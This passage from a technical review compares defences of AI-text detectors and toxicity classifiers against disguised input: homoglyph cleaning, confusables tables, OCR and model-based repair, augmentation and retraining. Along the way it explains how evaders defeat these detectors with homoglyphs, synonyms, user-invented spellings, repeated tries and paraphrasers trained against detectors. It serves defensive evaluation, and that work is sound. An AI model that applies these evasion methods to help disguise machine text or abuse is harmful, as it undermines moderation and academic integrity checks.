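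They blame the full list's errors on its wide groups. For example, it turns a look-alike of capital "I" into a small "l", so a disguised "It" comes back as "lt". That explains the lower detection on altered texts. The extra false positives must have another cause, since ordinary English texts seldom contain such look-alikes. The full list changed 330 of RAID's 2,160 unaltered documents, compared with 60 for the short table. Many of those changes probably affected curly quotation marks, dashes and other symbols common in ordinary writing, and removing them may affect a detector's output.

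Part of the increase may come from collapsing spaces rather than from the longer list. On texts with extra spaces, the version with the full list restored at least 92% of detections for every detector, while the short table alone restored none for the RoBERTa classifier. A list of single characters cannot remove extra spaces, so the program with the full list seems to have collapsed them as well. When Shill and Nandi added that step to the short table, false positives rose for the RoBERTa classifier, which is one of the four in the last column. The longer list may therefore be responsible for only three of the four increases.

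An operator who prefers the full list can set the threshold again on cleaned human texts. This is legitimate because the operator cleans every incoming text and doesn't need to know which ones somebody has altered. The false-positive rate then returns to its target, but the detection rate usually falls somewhat.

On DetectRL, detectors recovered only 16% to 91% of their detections, so the restored percentages do not apply there. Shill and Nandi attribute the shortfall to DetectRL's homoglyph program, which also swaps words. The characters that the short table left in place may also explain some of it.

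### Text that is really in Cyrillic or Greek

A table that helps with disguised English can corrupt ordinary Russian text. The 47 pairs turn "Москва" ("Moscow") into "Mocквa", which has four Latin letters and two Cyrillic ones and is the kind of mixed word the program was meant to remove. The table can also corrupt Greek symbols in English texts. In a scientific abstract, it turns the correlation "ρ = 0.05" into "p = 0.05", which a reader would take for a measure of statistical significance.

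The simplest protection is to apply the table only to words that mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium's method for finding them gives each character a set of scripts in which people use it, and counts a word as mixed if its characters have no script in common. "Сirсlе" with three Cyrillic letters is mixed, but "Circ1e" with a digit is not, because digits belong to every script. Under this rule, a program would repair "pаrcel" but leave "Москва" and a lone "ρ" unchanged.

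The rule misses words written entirely in look-alikes. Cyrillic has a look-alike for every letter of "scope", so "ѕсоре" counts as an ordinary Cyrillic word. A program could also convert such words when the rest of the message is in English, but it would occasionally be wrong. For example, it would change the Russian word "сор" ("litter"), quoted in an English sentence, to "cop".

Neither Shill and Nandi nor Mady and colleagues measured this damage, because all their texts were in English. Mady and colleagues call it an open question whether their method would work for other scripts. A platform with Russian, Greek or Bulgarian users should measure the false-positive rate on those users' messages separately before switching on any table.

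### Cleaning the training texts or the input

A developer can clean the training texts, the texts that the finished classifier receives, or both. Mady and colleagues tested all four combinations, including no cleaning, on a DeBERTa-based detector of AI-generated text. They built each version with and without 30 added statistics, such as sentence length, for a total of eight detectors. The training data was about 1.55 million English texts, a third of them from RAID, which supplies each text in an original and eleven altered versions. RAID's organisers then scored the detectors on 672,000 texts whose labels the researchers never saw.

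The table gives the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate by the four detectors without the added statistics.

| Training texts | Input | Unaltered | Homoglyphs | Zero-width characters | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 95.3% | 11.05% | 1.12% | 79.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 97.2% | 85.78% | 73.80% | 93.8% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
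| Raw | Cleaned | 96.98% | 96.98% | 96.98% | 96.6% |

The paper's discussion attributes one of these figures to the wrong detector. It says that a detector trained on cleaned texts improved from 11.05% to 96.98% when its input was cleaned too. In the detailed results, that detector reached 95.4%, and the 96.98% belongs to the detector trained on raw texts. Cleaning the input therefore raised the score by about 84 points for the detector trained on cleaned texts and 11 points for the one trained on raw texts. The two figures in the abstract, 11.05% and 96.98%, come from detectors that differ in both their training texts and their input.

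The 11.05%, which an appendix also describes as detection with no defence, comes from a detector that had never been trained on homoglyphs. A developer who added no defence would train on RAID as it comes and score raw input, and that detector caught 85.78%. The 11.05% also depends on a strict threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector not trained on homoglyphs caught 43% of the machine texts containing them.

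Cleaning the training texts had this effect because it removed RAID's altered examples, which would otherwise have augmented the training data. Once a program reverses a homoglyph swap, the altered text is identical to its original, and routine deduplication deletes it. Cleaning a sample of 1,892 RAID texts left 1,223 distinct texts, a loss of 35.4%.

Mady and colleagues name homoglyphs, zero-width characters and extra spaces as alterations that cleaning removes. These three of the twelve versions would make up only 25% of the texts, less than the measured loss. Inserted paragraph breaks are probably a fourth, since the pipeline collapses them too and, after cleaning, those texts are detected at exactly the same rate as unaltered ones. Four of twelve would be 33%, close to the measured loss.

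The detector trained on raw texts may owe part of its 85.78% to treating homoglyphs as a sign of machine writing. RAID contributed about 399,000 machine texts and 132,000 human ones. If both were spread evenly over the twelve versions, about three-quarters of the training texts with homoglyphs were machine-written, although the whole training set was balanced. The study does not report how often the detector flagged human texts with homoglyphs, so the results cannot show whether it learned this shortcut. Cleaning the input avoids the problem because it removes the homoglyphs before the detector scores the text.

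Cleaning barely reduced performance on unaltered texts. For the detector trained on raw texts, it lowered detection of unaltered machine texts by 0.2 points. If that difference is real, cleaning increases the number of machine texts detected once more than about 1.7% of them contain homoglyphs (0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 11.2)). On two other collections, which contain no homoglyphs, cleaning left the AUROC the same to four decimal places.

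The advantage of raw over cleaned training texts is much less certain. Mady and colleagues trained each detector only once. When they trained one configuration with three different seeds, its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate varied by 10.68 points. The fall to 11.05% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 95.4% and 96.98% could easily be. The detectors using cleaned texts were also trained on about 35% fewer RAID texts, which may partly explain any difference between the two groups.

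The results therefore give a strong reason to clean the input, and an equally strong reason not to clean only the training texts. When the input was cleaned, the choice of training texts made little measurable difference. Raw training texts still seem better because they offer some protection when an evader uses a character that is missing from the table.

The added statistics lowered the overall detection rate in all four combinations, by between 0.1 and 7.1 points. They reduced the loss from homoglyphs when the training texts were cleaned and the input was raw, but detection was still only 32.8%.

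Fast-DetectGPT has no training stage, so its results show more clearly what cleaning the input does on its own. When the researchers ran it on GPT-Neo, cleaning raised its AUROC from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with homoglyphs and from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with zero-width characters. On the other ten versions of the texts, cleaning changed AUROC by between −0.025 and +0.005. These results agree with Shill and Nandi's for the same detector and suggest that an operator can add cleaning to an existing detector without retraining it.

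### Repair without a fixed table

A table gives each character one replacement, but the right replacement for some characters depends on the context. The digit 1 stands for "i" in "th1s", for "l" in "1ook" and for itself in "10". Unicode's list of look-alikes would turn "th1s" into "thls". A table also misses any look-alike that nobody has added to it. Repairing such words requires a program that uses the surrounding text.

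*The Lies Characters Tell* (2025) prompted large language models to normalise hate-speech tweets. A model can infer from the rest of the sentence that "th1s" means "this", and it may recognise a character that is missing from every table. The operator pays for an extra run of a large model on each message. The model may also correct the writer's grammar or soften an insult, and softening an insult could change the correct label.

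Unwanted rewriting is a particular problem for detectors of AI-generated text. Shill and Nandi tested a related defence on 100 human and 100 machine texts. A program paraphrased each text five times, and Fast-DetectGPT scored the paraphrases instead of the original. The AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on ordinary texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on machine texts that someone had already paraphrased. The paraphrases took on the program's own style, which hid much of the difference between human and machine writing. A model that only repairs spelling should do less harm, but any rephrasing it does still removes some of the evidence of who wrote the text.

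A developer can limit this by accepting the model's version of a word only if it has the same skeleton as the original. "Parcel" would pass as a repair of "pаrcel", but "package" would not. The check would also reject a correct repair if the look-alike character is missing from Unicode's list. It would reject "this" as a repair of "th1s" too, because the prototype of "1" is "l" rather than "i".

A smaller model trained for the purpose, like those that *BitAbuse* uses to restore phishing messages, costs less to run. Real phishing messages are valuable training data because they contain the substitutions that criminals actually use. As with augmentation, the developer has to test the model on substitutions that were not in its training data. The model should also skip web addresses and payment codes, which have no ordinary spelling to restore.

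Boucher and colleagues proposed a repair that uses the appearance of characters instead of their code points. A program draws the text as an image, and optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the image back into text. Invisible characters don't appear in the image, and a Cyrillic "а" in an English word looks like a Latin "a", so the software can read it as one. The method needs no list of look-alikes and can handle those new to Unicode, as long as the font can draw them.

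Converting every message to an image and reading it with OCR takes far more computing than looking up characters in a table. OCR also makes mistakes on undisguised text, especially with similar shapes such as "rn" and "m" or "l" and "I". If it misread one character in a hundred, a 2,000-character essay would gain 20 errors, affecting about 6% of its words. In Wolff and Wolff's test, misspelling a similar share of words was enough to severely impair a detector. On undisguised text, OCR could therefore do as much damage as the disguises it is meant to remove.

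An operator can reduce both cost and errors by cleaning each text with a fixed table first and sending it to a language model or OCR only if unexpected characters remain. Most English messages would then skip the second step. Messages disguised entirely with ordinary digits and letters, such as "th1s" or "rnoney", would skip it too, so the operator needs a separate check for them.

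## What a determined evader can still do

Tests with random changes measure how a classifier handles an average altered text, but an evader needs only one version that gets through. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, tested Perspective, Google's moderation service, on 200 toxic comments. Perspective flagged about 95% of the originals and 82% of copies in which a program had randomly respelled half of the words. When a program searched for the most damaging spellings, Perspective flagged 12%. The paper reports these figures as precision, but they must be the share of comments flagged, because every comment was toxic. The searching program also had more spellings to choose from, which explains part of the gap.

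Searching works so well because even a short comment can have millions of readable versions. Suppose an abusive comment has ten words, each with four readable misspellings besides the normal spelling. The comment then has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible versions. A classifier that catches 98% of them still misses about 195,000.

### Ten tries against two defences

The two main defences, training on altered copies and cleaning the input, respond very differently to repeated tries. Mady and colleagues' detector of AI-generated text, when it had trained on raw texts and read raw input, missed about 14% of machine texts with homoglyphs. Suppose that an evader tries k versions of one text and that each has the same independent chance p of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is

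1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.14 and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because the 14% is a share of texts, each scored with one set of swaps, and some texts may be much easier to disguise than others. The table shows three ways the same 14% could arise.

| How the misses are spread | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every text has a 14% chance on every try | 14% | 53% | 78% | 95% |
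| Half the texts have a 28% chance, the rest have none | 14% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| 14% of texts always get through, the rest never do | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Differences between texts always lower the result, so 78% is the most that ten random tries could achieve on average. We cannot tell from Mady and colleagues' data which row is closest to the truth, because the data contain only one homoglyph version of each text. An evader who sees the detector's scores can do better than random tries by keeping the swaps that lowered the score and adding new ones.

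If cleaning uses a confusables table that covers every character the evader uses, all ten versions turn back into the same text and receive the same score. Submitting all ten then gives the evader no better chance than submitting the unaltered text once.

This protection depends entirely on which characters the table covers, and the table of 47 pairs missed 38% of the swapped characters in DetectRL. Even high coverage means little against an adaptive evader, who knows or guesses the defence and can use only characters missing from the table, since Unicode's list is public. A classifier trained on altered copies may still catch some of those texts, but the first calculation applies again.

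Repeated attempts help only if the evader learns which one worked. Someone who posts on a forum can see whether a comment stays up. A student usually cannot see the teacher's detector, but can try out text on another one at home. All nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested use publicly available models.

### Rewording

No character table can undo a change of words. Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors of AI-generated text after replacing a median of 21% of the words in each text with synonyms. They kept the thresholds that had flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows results for six of the detectors.

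| Detector | Machine texts caught, unaltered | Machine texts caught, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-Neo | 69% | 22% |
| Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-2 XL | 58% | 23% |
| Lastde | 41% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 17% |

The first four detectors score texts by token probability, so a less common synonym makes machine text look more human. Human text already contains more surprising words, so its scores change less. For Binoculars, the synonyms moved the scores of machine texts about two and a half times as far towards "human" as they moved the scores of human texts.

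Cleaning restored none of the documents. Their similarity to the originals was 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after, so a detector given the cleaned version still gets practically the same altered text.

Synonyms lowered the AUROC of the two trained classifiers, RADAR and RoBERTa, by less than 0.03, and Shill and Nandi write that synonyms barely affect them. At the fixed threshold, however, RADAR caught a third fewer machine texts. Switching to either classifier would not help an operator much, because Binoculars caught a larger share of machine texts with synonyms than RADAR or RoBERTa caught without them.

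These losses came from a program that never used the detectors. An evader who trains a rewriting program against detectors can cause far larger losses. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 experiment by Ranganath and Ramesh, who trained a paraphrasing model with rewards for evading several detectors. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detectors caught on average 0.1% of its texts, whereas Binoculars caught 68% of the texts that DIPPER had paraphrased.

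### Spellings that people invent

People who evade moderation systems seldom alter words by the rules that researchers program. Le and colleagues used existing attack programs to generate altered spellings of a list of offensive words, then searched for those spellings in 34 million comments on online news. Of about 19,000 spellings from DeepWordBug, a program they describe as using homoglyphs, only 51 appeared.

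The program ANTHRO uses spellings that people have actually written. It collected more than 600,000 of them from 18 million texts, grouping words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters, such as "democrats" and "demokRATs". To attack a classifier, it first estimates which words most influence the decision. It then takes those words one at a time, tries their recorded spellings and keeps the one that lowers the score most, stopping when the label changes.

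The researchers attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They applied up to three cleaning steps to the text before classification: removing accents, converting homoglyphs, and correcting spelling with the neural program NeuSpell. The table shows attack success rates averaged over both models and all three tasks.

| Attack | Main kind of change | No added cleaning | All three cleaning steps |
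|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Accented letters | 54% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | Homoglyphs | 51% | 2% |
| TextBugger | Imitated typing errors | 81% | 66% |
| ANTHRO | Spellings collected from users | 80% | 74% |

Converting accents and homoglyphs to plain characters nearly eliminated the attacks that depended on them, even before spelling correction. The spelling corrector did much less against ANTHRO, because that attack tries many spellings and needs only one that the corrector fails to repair.

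Letter case helped ANTHRO too. Cleaning reduced its success rate against an uncased BERT from 75% to 63%. Spellings such as "democRATs" can still mislead RoBERTa, and cleaning reduced ANTHRO's success rate against that model only from 85% to 84%. The two models also differ in other ways, so case may not explain the whole difference.

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used ANTHRO's spellings without searching for the most damaging ones or testing them on Perspective first. They respelled one important word in each toxic comment and asked crowdworkers to reject implausible results, which left 1,339 comments. That one change per comment reduced the share Perspective flagged from 81% to 67%.

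Four spelling correctors restored between 58% and 76% of the altered words. They did well on changes of case, partly because the researchers lower-cased the results before comparing them. They restored between 32% and 81% of words containing digits or symbols. The corrector that did best on those words always offered a guess, which is useful here but could wrongly change names and slang in ordinary comments.

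### Kinds of change that are new to the classifier

Training on one kind of change may give little protection against another. In *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset with nine kinds of change and fine-tuned a separate BERT classifier on each. Half of the texts were toxic, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier trained on look-alike characters scored 81% on new texts with such characters, but between 54% and 68% on six other kinds of change, such as repeated letters and abbreviations. It did no better than chance on comments that opened with irrelevant words or a claim of expertise.

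Protection also carried over better in one direction than the other. Training on homoglyphs gave 68% accuracy on repeated letters, but training on repeated letters gave only 50% on homoglyphs. The homoglyphs in the published examples include digits, as in "idi0t", so these figures cover more than foreign letters.

This test was harsher than ordinary augmentation because each classifier trained on about 2,600 texts of one kind, with no unaltered texts among them. The dataset also contains only altered texts that had already fooled a detector, so existing systems were bound to do badly on it. Perspective's fall from 87% to 65% therefore does not measure how often it fails in use.

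Emmery, Kádár and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, tested whether replacing words could hide bullying messages from a classifier. Their programs replaced words that influenced a different classifier's decisions, without checking the effect on the one under test. A BERT classifier caught 54% of the original bullying messages and 39% of those with replacements suggested by another BERT model.

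Training the classifier on copies of messages altered with BERT's suggestions raised its true-positive rate by 20 points on messages altered the same way and by an average of 16 points on messages altered by seven other methods. Training it on copies from Easy Data Augmentation, which uses a thesaurus and random edits, raised the rate by 27 points on messages altered the same way. On messages altered by the seven other methods, the effect ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 3.

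Training can therefore help against rewording, while cleaning cannot, and substitutes suggested by a language model transferred much better than simple random edits. But the researchers added altered copies of only the bullying messages. This raised the share of bullying in the training data from 6% to 28%, which could make a classifier flag more messages of every kind. The higher share cannot be the whole explanation, because adding a similar number of copies from the thesaurus program did not have the same effect. F1 on ordinary messages fell from 0.563 to 0.538 when the training data included BERT's copies. The study does not report how often the new classifier flagged harmless messages with replaced words.

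Evaders can also combine different kinds of changes. Le and colleagues built a classifier that uses how words sound instead of how they are spelled, and it resisted ANTHRO, an attack whose spellings mostly preserve the sound. The classifier became vulnerable again when they added TextBugger's typing errors to the attack, some of which change the sound.

### Effort and readability

Searching for spellings that evade a classifier takes many queries. Suppose a program queries the classifier once for each word of a 20-word comment to find the most influential words, then tries ten spellings for each of the top five. That makes 70 queries. A platform can make this search slow and conspicuous by limiting how often people can post and watching for dozens of nearly identical comments. But these limits don't apply to an evader who prepares the attack on another classifier. Le and colleagues found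 that attacks prepared on their own BERT model also worked against Perspective.

How readable the text stays depends on the change. Most readers cannot tell a close homoglyph from the original letter. In *NoisyHate*, crowdworkers rejected more than 30% of the sentences with dropped letters or special characters, but only about 11% of those in which capitals formed a new word, as in "repubLIEcans". Le and colleagues also asked people to compare ANTHRO's texts with TextBugger's. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, crowdworkers gave ANTHRO 0.82 for keeping the original meaning, and professional annotators gave it 0.75. The comparison shows that some disguises are easier to read than others, but it does not measure how much readability either one loses compared with the original text.

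It is less clear how much synonyms harm a text. Shill and Nandi's altered texts scored 0.92 for similarity of meaning, against 0.87 for paraphrases, but a program calculated those scores and no reader checked them. A fifth of the words in an essay is a lot to replace automatically, and a teacher may notice the odd choices. Any harm therefore matters more in an essay, where the evader wants a good mark, than in an insult, which only needs to be understood.

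### Odd characters as a signal

An operator can also look for signs of disguise. This works well for words that mix alphabets, provided the operator checks for them before cleaning the text, because cleaning removes the evidence. It does not work for synonyms, which contain no unusual characters.

Odd spellings fall between these cases. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe a database of more than two million words and spellings from real texts, which a program updates with recent Twitter posts. They suggest that a classifier could use altered spelling as a further sign of hostile intent. When they added altered spellings to a Twitter search for "democrats", the share of negative tweets rose from 67% to 87%. For "vaccine", it rose from 46% to 61%.

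Negative tweets are not necessarily abusive, though. Most of the negative tweets with altered spellings of "vaccine" objected to compulsory vaccination or raised doubts about safety and effectiveness. Other people write "suic1de" so they can talk about suicide without triggering a platform's filter, and some of them may need help.

Altered spellings can be a useful sign of abuse and still produce mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments are abusive, and that altered spellings appear in a third of the abusive comments and 2% of the harmless ones. Flagging every comment with an altered spelling would catch about 33 abusive comments and 198 harmless ones, so only one flag in seven would be correct. An operator could use these flags to choose comments for human review, but should not delete comments because of them.

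### Retraining

Operators can also watch for new disguises and retrain, and there is good evidence that this works on old ones. *NoisyHate* lists four altered sentences that had evaded Perspective in earlier studies, scoring between 0.07 and 0.27, but scored between 0.55 and 0.88 in 2022. Four published examples are a small sample, though, and Google may have trained on them or on very similar texts. In the same study, Perspective still lost 14 points on the new spellings.

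Retraining a classifier on new kinds of change can also make it less accurate on earlier ones. In the 2024 toxicity study, Kang and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on the nine kinds of change in turn. Its final accuracy on homoglyphs was 55%, compared with 81% for a classifier trained on them alone. When the researchers kept a few earlier texts and trained the classifier to represent them as before, it scored 79%.

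*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this. Its system uses a large language model to explain what a disguised comment might mean, and gives the classifier that explanation along with the comment. It also trains the classifier to rely on features that separate toxic from harmless texts, and it keeps some earlier examples. After all nine kinds of change, its average accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 78.3% for plain retraining. Removing the explanations from training lowered accuracy to 82.0%, a larger drop than removing any other single part caused.

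The two studies give different results for how much a classifier forgets under plain retraining, so the amount is less clear than either study suggests. For one order of the nine changes, the 2024 study reports a final accuracy of 65.6% with plain retraining, while the 2026 study reports 79.5%. The order seems to be the same in both, because four other methods have identical scores. Neither study explains why the results for plain retraining differ.

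The larger problem is the time it takes to notice a new kind of disguise, because the classifier doesn't flag comments that evade it. *ContiGuard* received 2,584 labelled training texts as soon as each new kind appeared, so it didn't face this delay. With a fifth of those texts, training took only about nine minutes per kind, and the system still performed well. To find new disguises, moderators need to read a random sample of unflagged comments and follow up complaints from users.

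Once moderators have recognised a change that follows a rule, a program can apply it to texts that are already labelled, which is how the researchers made their dataset. The operator can then retrain the classifier within hours. Invented spellings follow no rule, so the operator has to keep collecting them. Retraining can shorten the time that each disguise works, but evaders can still use it until the operator notices.

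### Judging a claim of robustness

Anyone who reads that a classifier is robust should ask four questions.

1. Who attacked it? Developers tend to test the changes that they had in mind when they built the defence. An outside team, or spellings collected from users, gives a harder test.
2. What did the attacker know? Someone who sees only verdicts has less to work with than someone who sees scores, and someone with a copy of the model can search without limit.
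3. How many tries did the attacker have for each text? A result for one try says little about a hundred.
4. Did the attacker know the defence, and could they change their method to suit it? Old attacks run against a new defence show only that it stops those attacks.

The table applies the questions to four of the results above.

| Result | Who chose the changes, and with what knowledge | Tries per text | Adapted to the defence? |
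|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars caught 30% of machine texts with synonyms | A program with no access to the detector | One | No |
| Perspective flagged 67% of respelled comments | A program that used another classifier to choose the word, then a random spelling | One | No |
| BERT caught 39% of bullying messages with replaced words | A program that used another classifier to choose the words | Up to five copies, none selected for success | No |
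| ANTHRO succeeded 74% of the time despite cleaning | A program that saw the defended classifier's scores | Many | Partly: it used those scores, but its list of spellings was fixed |

The first three rows probably understate what a determined person could do, since nobody searched for a version of the text that got past the classifier. In the fourth row, the attacker could search but could not add spellings designed to defeat the cleaning steps.

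A developer can answer all four questions in one claim, like this: "An outside team had our character table and 100 queries for each of 500 machine-written essays. We fixed the threshold in advance. Of the essays that the detector had previously caught, the team got 20% past it in altered versions that readers judged to have kept their meaning." The report should also give the success rate after one, ten and 100 queries, so that an operator who allows only ten can find the relevant figure.
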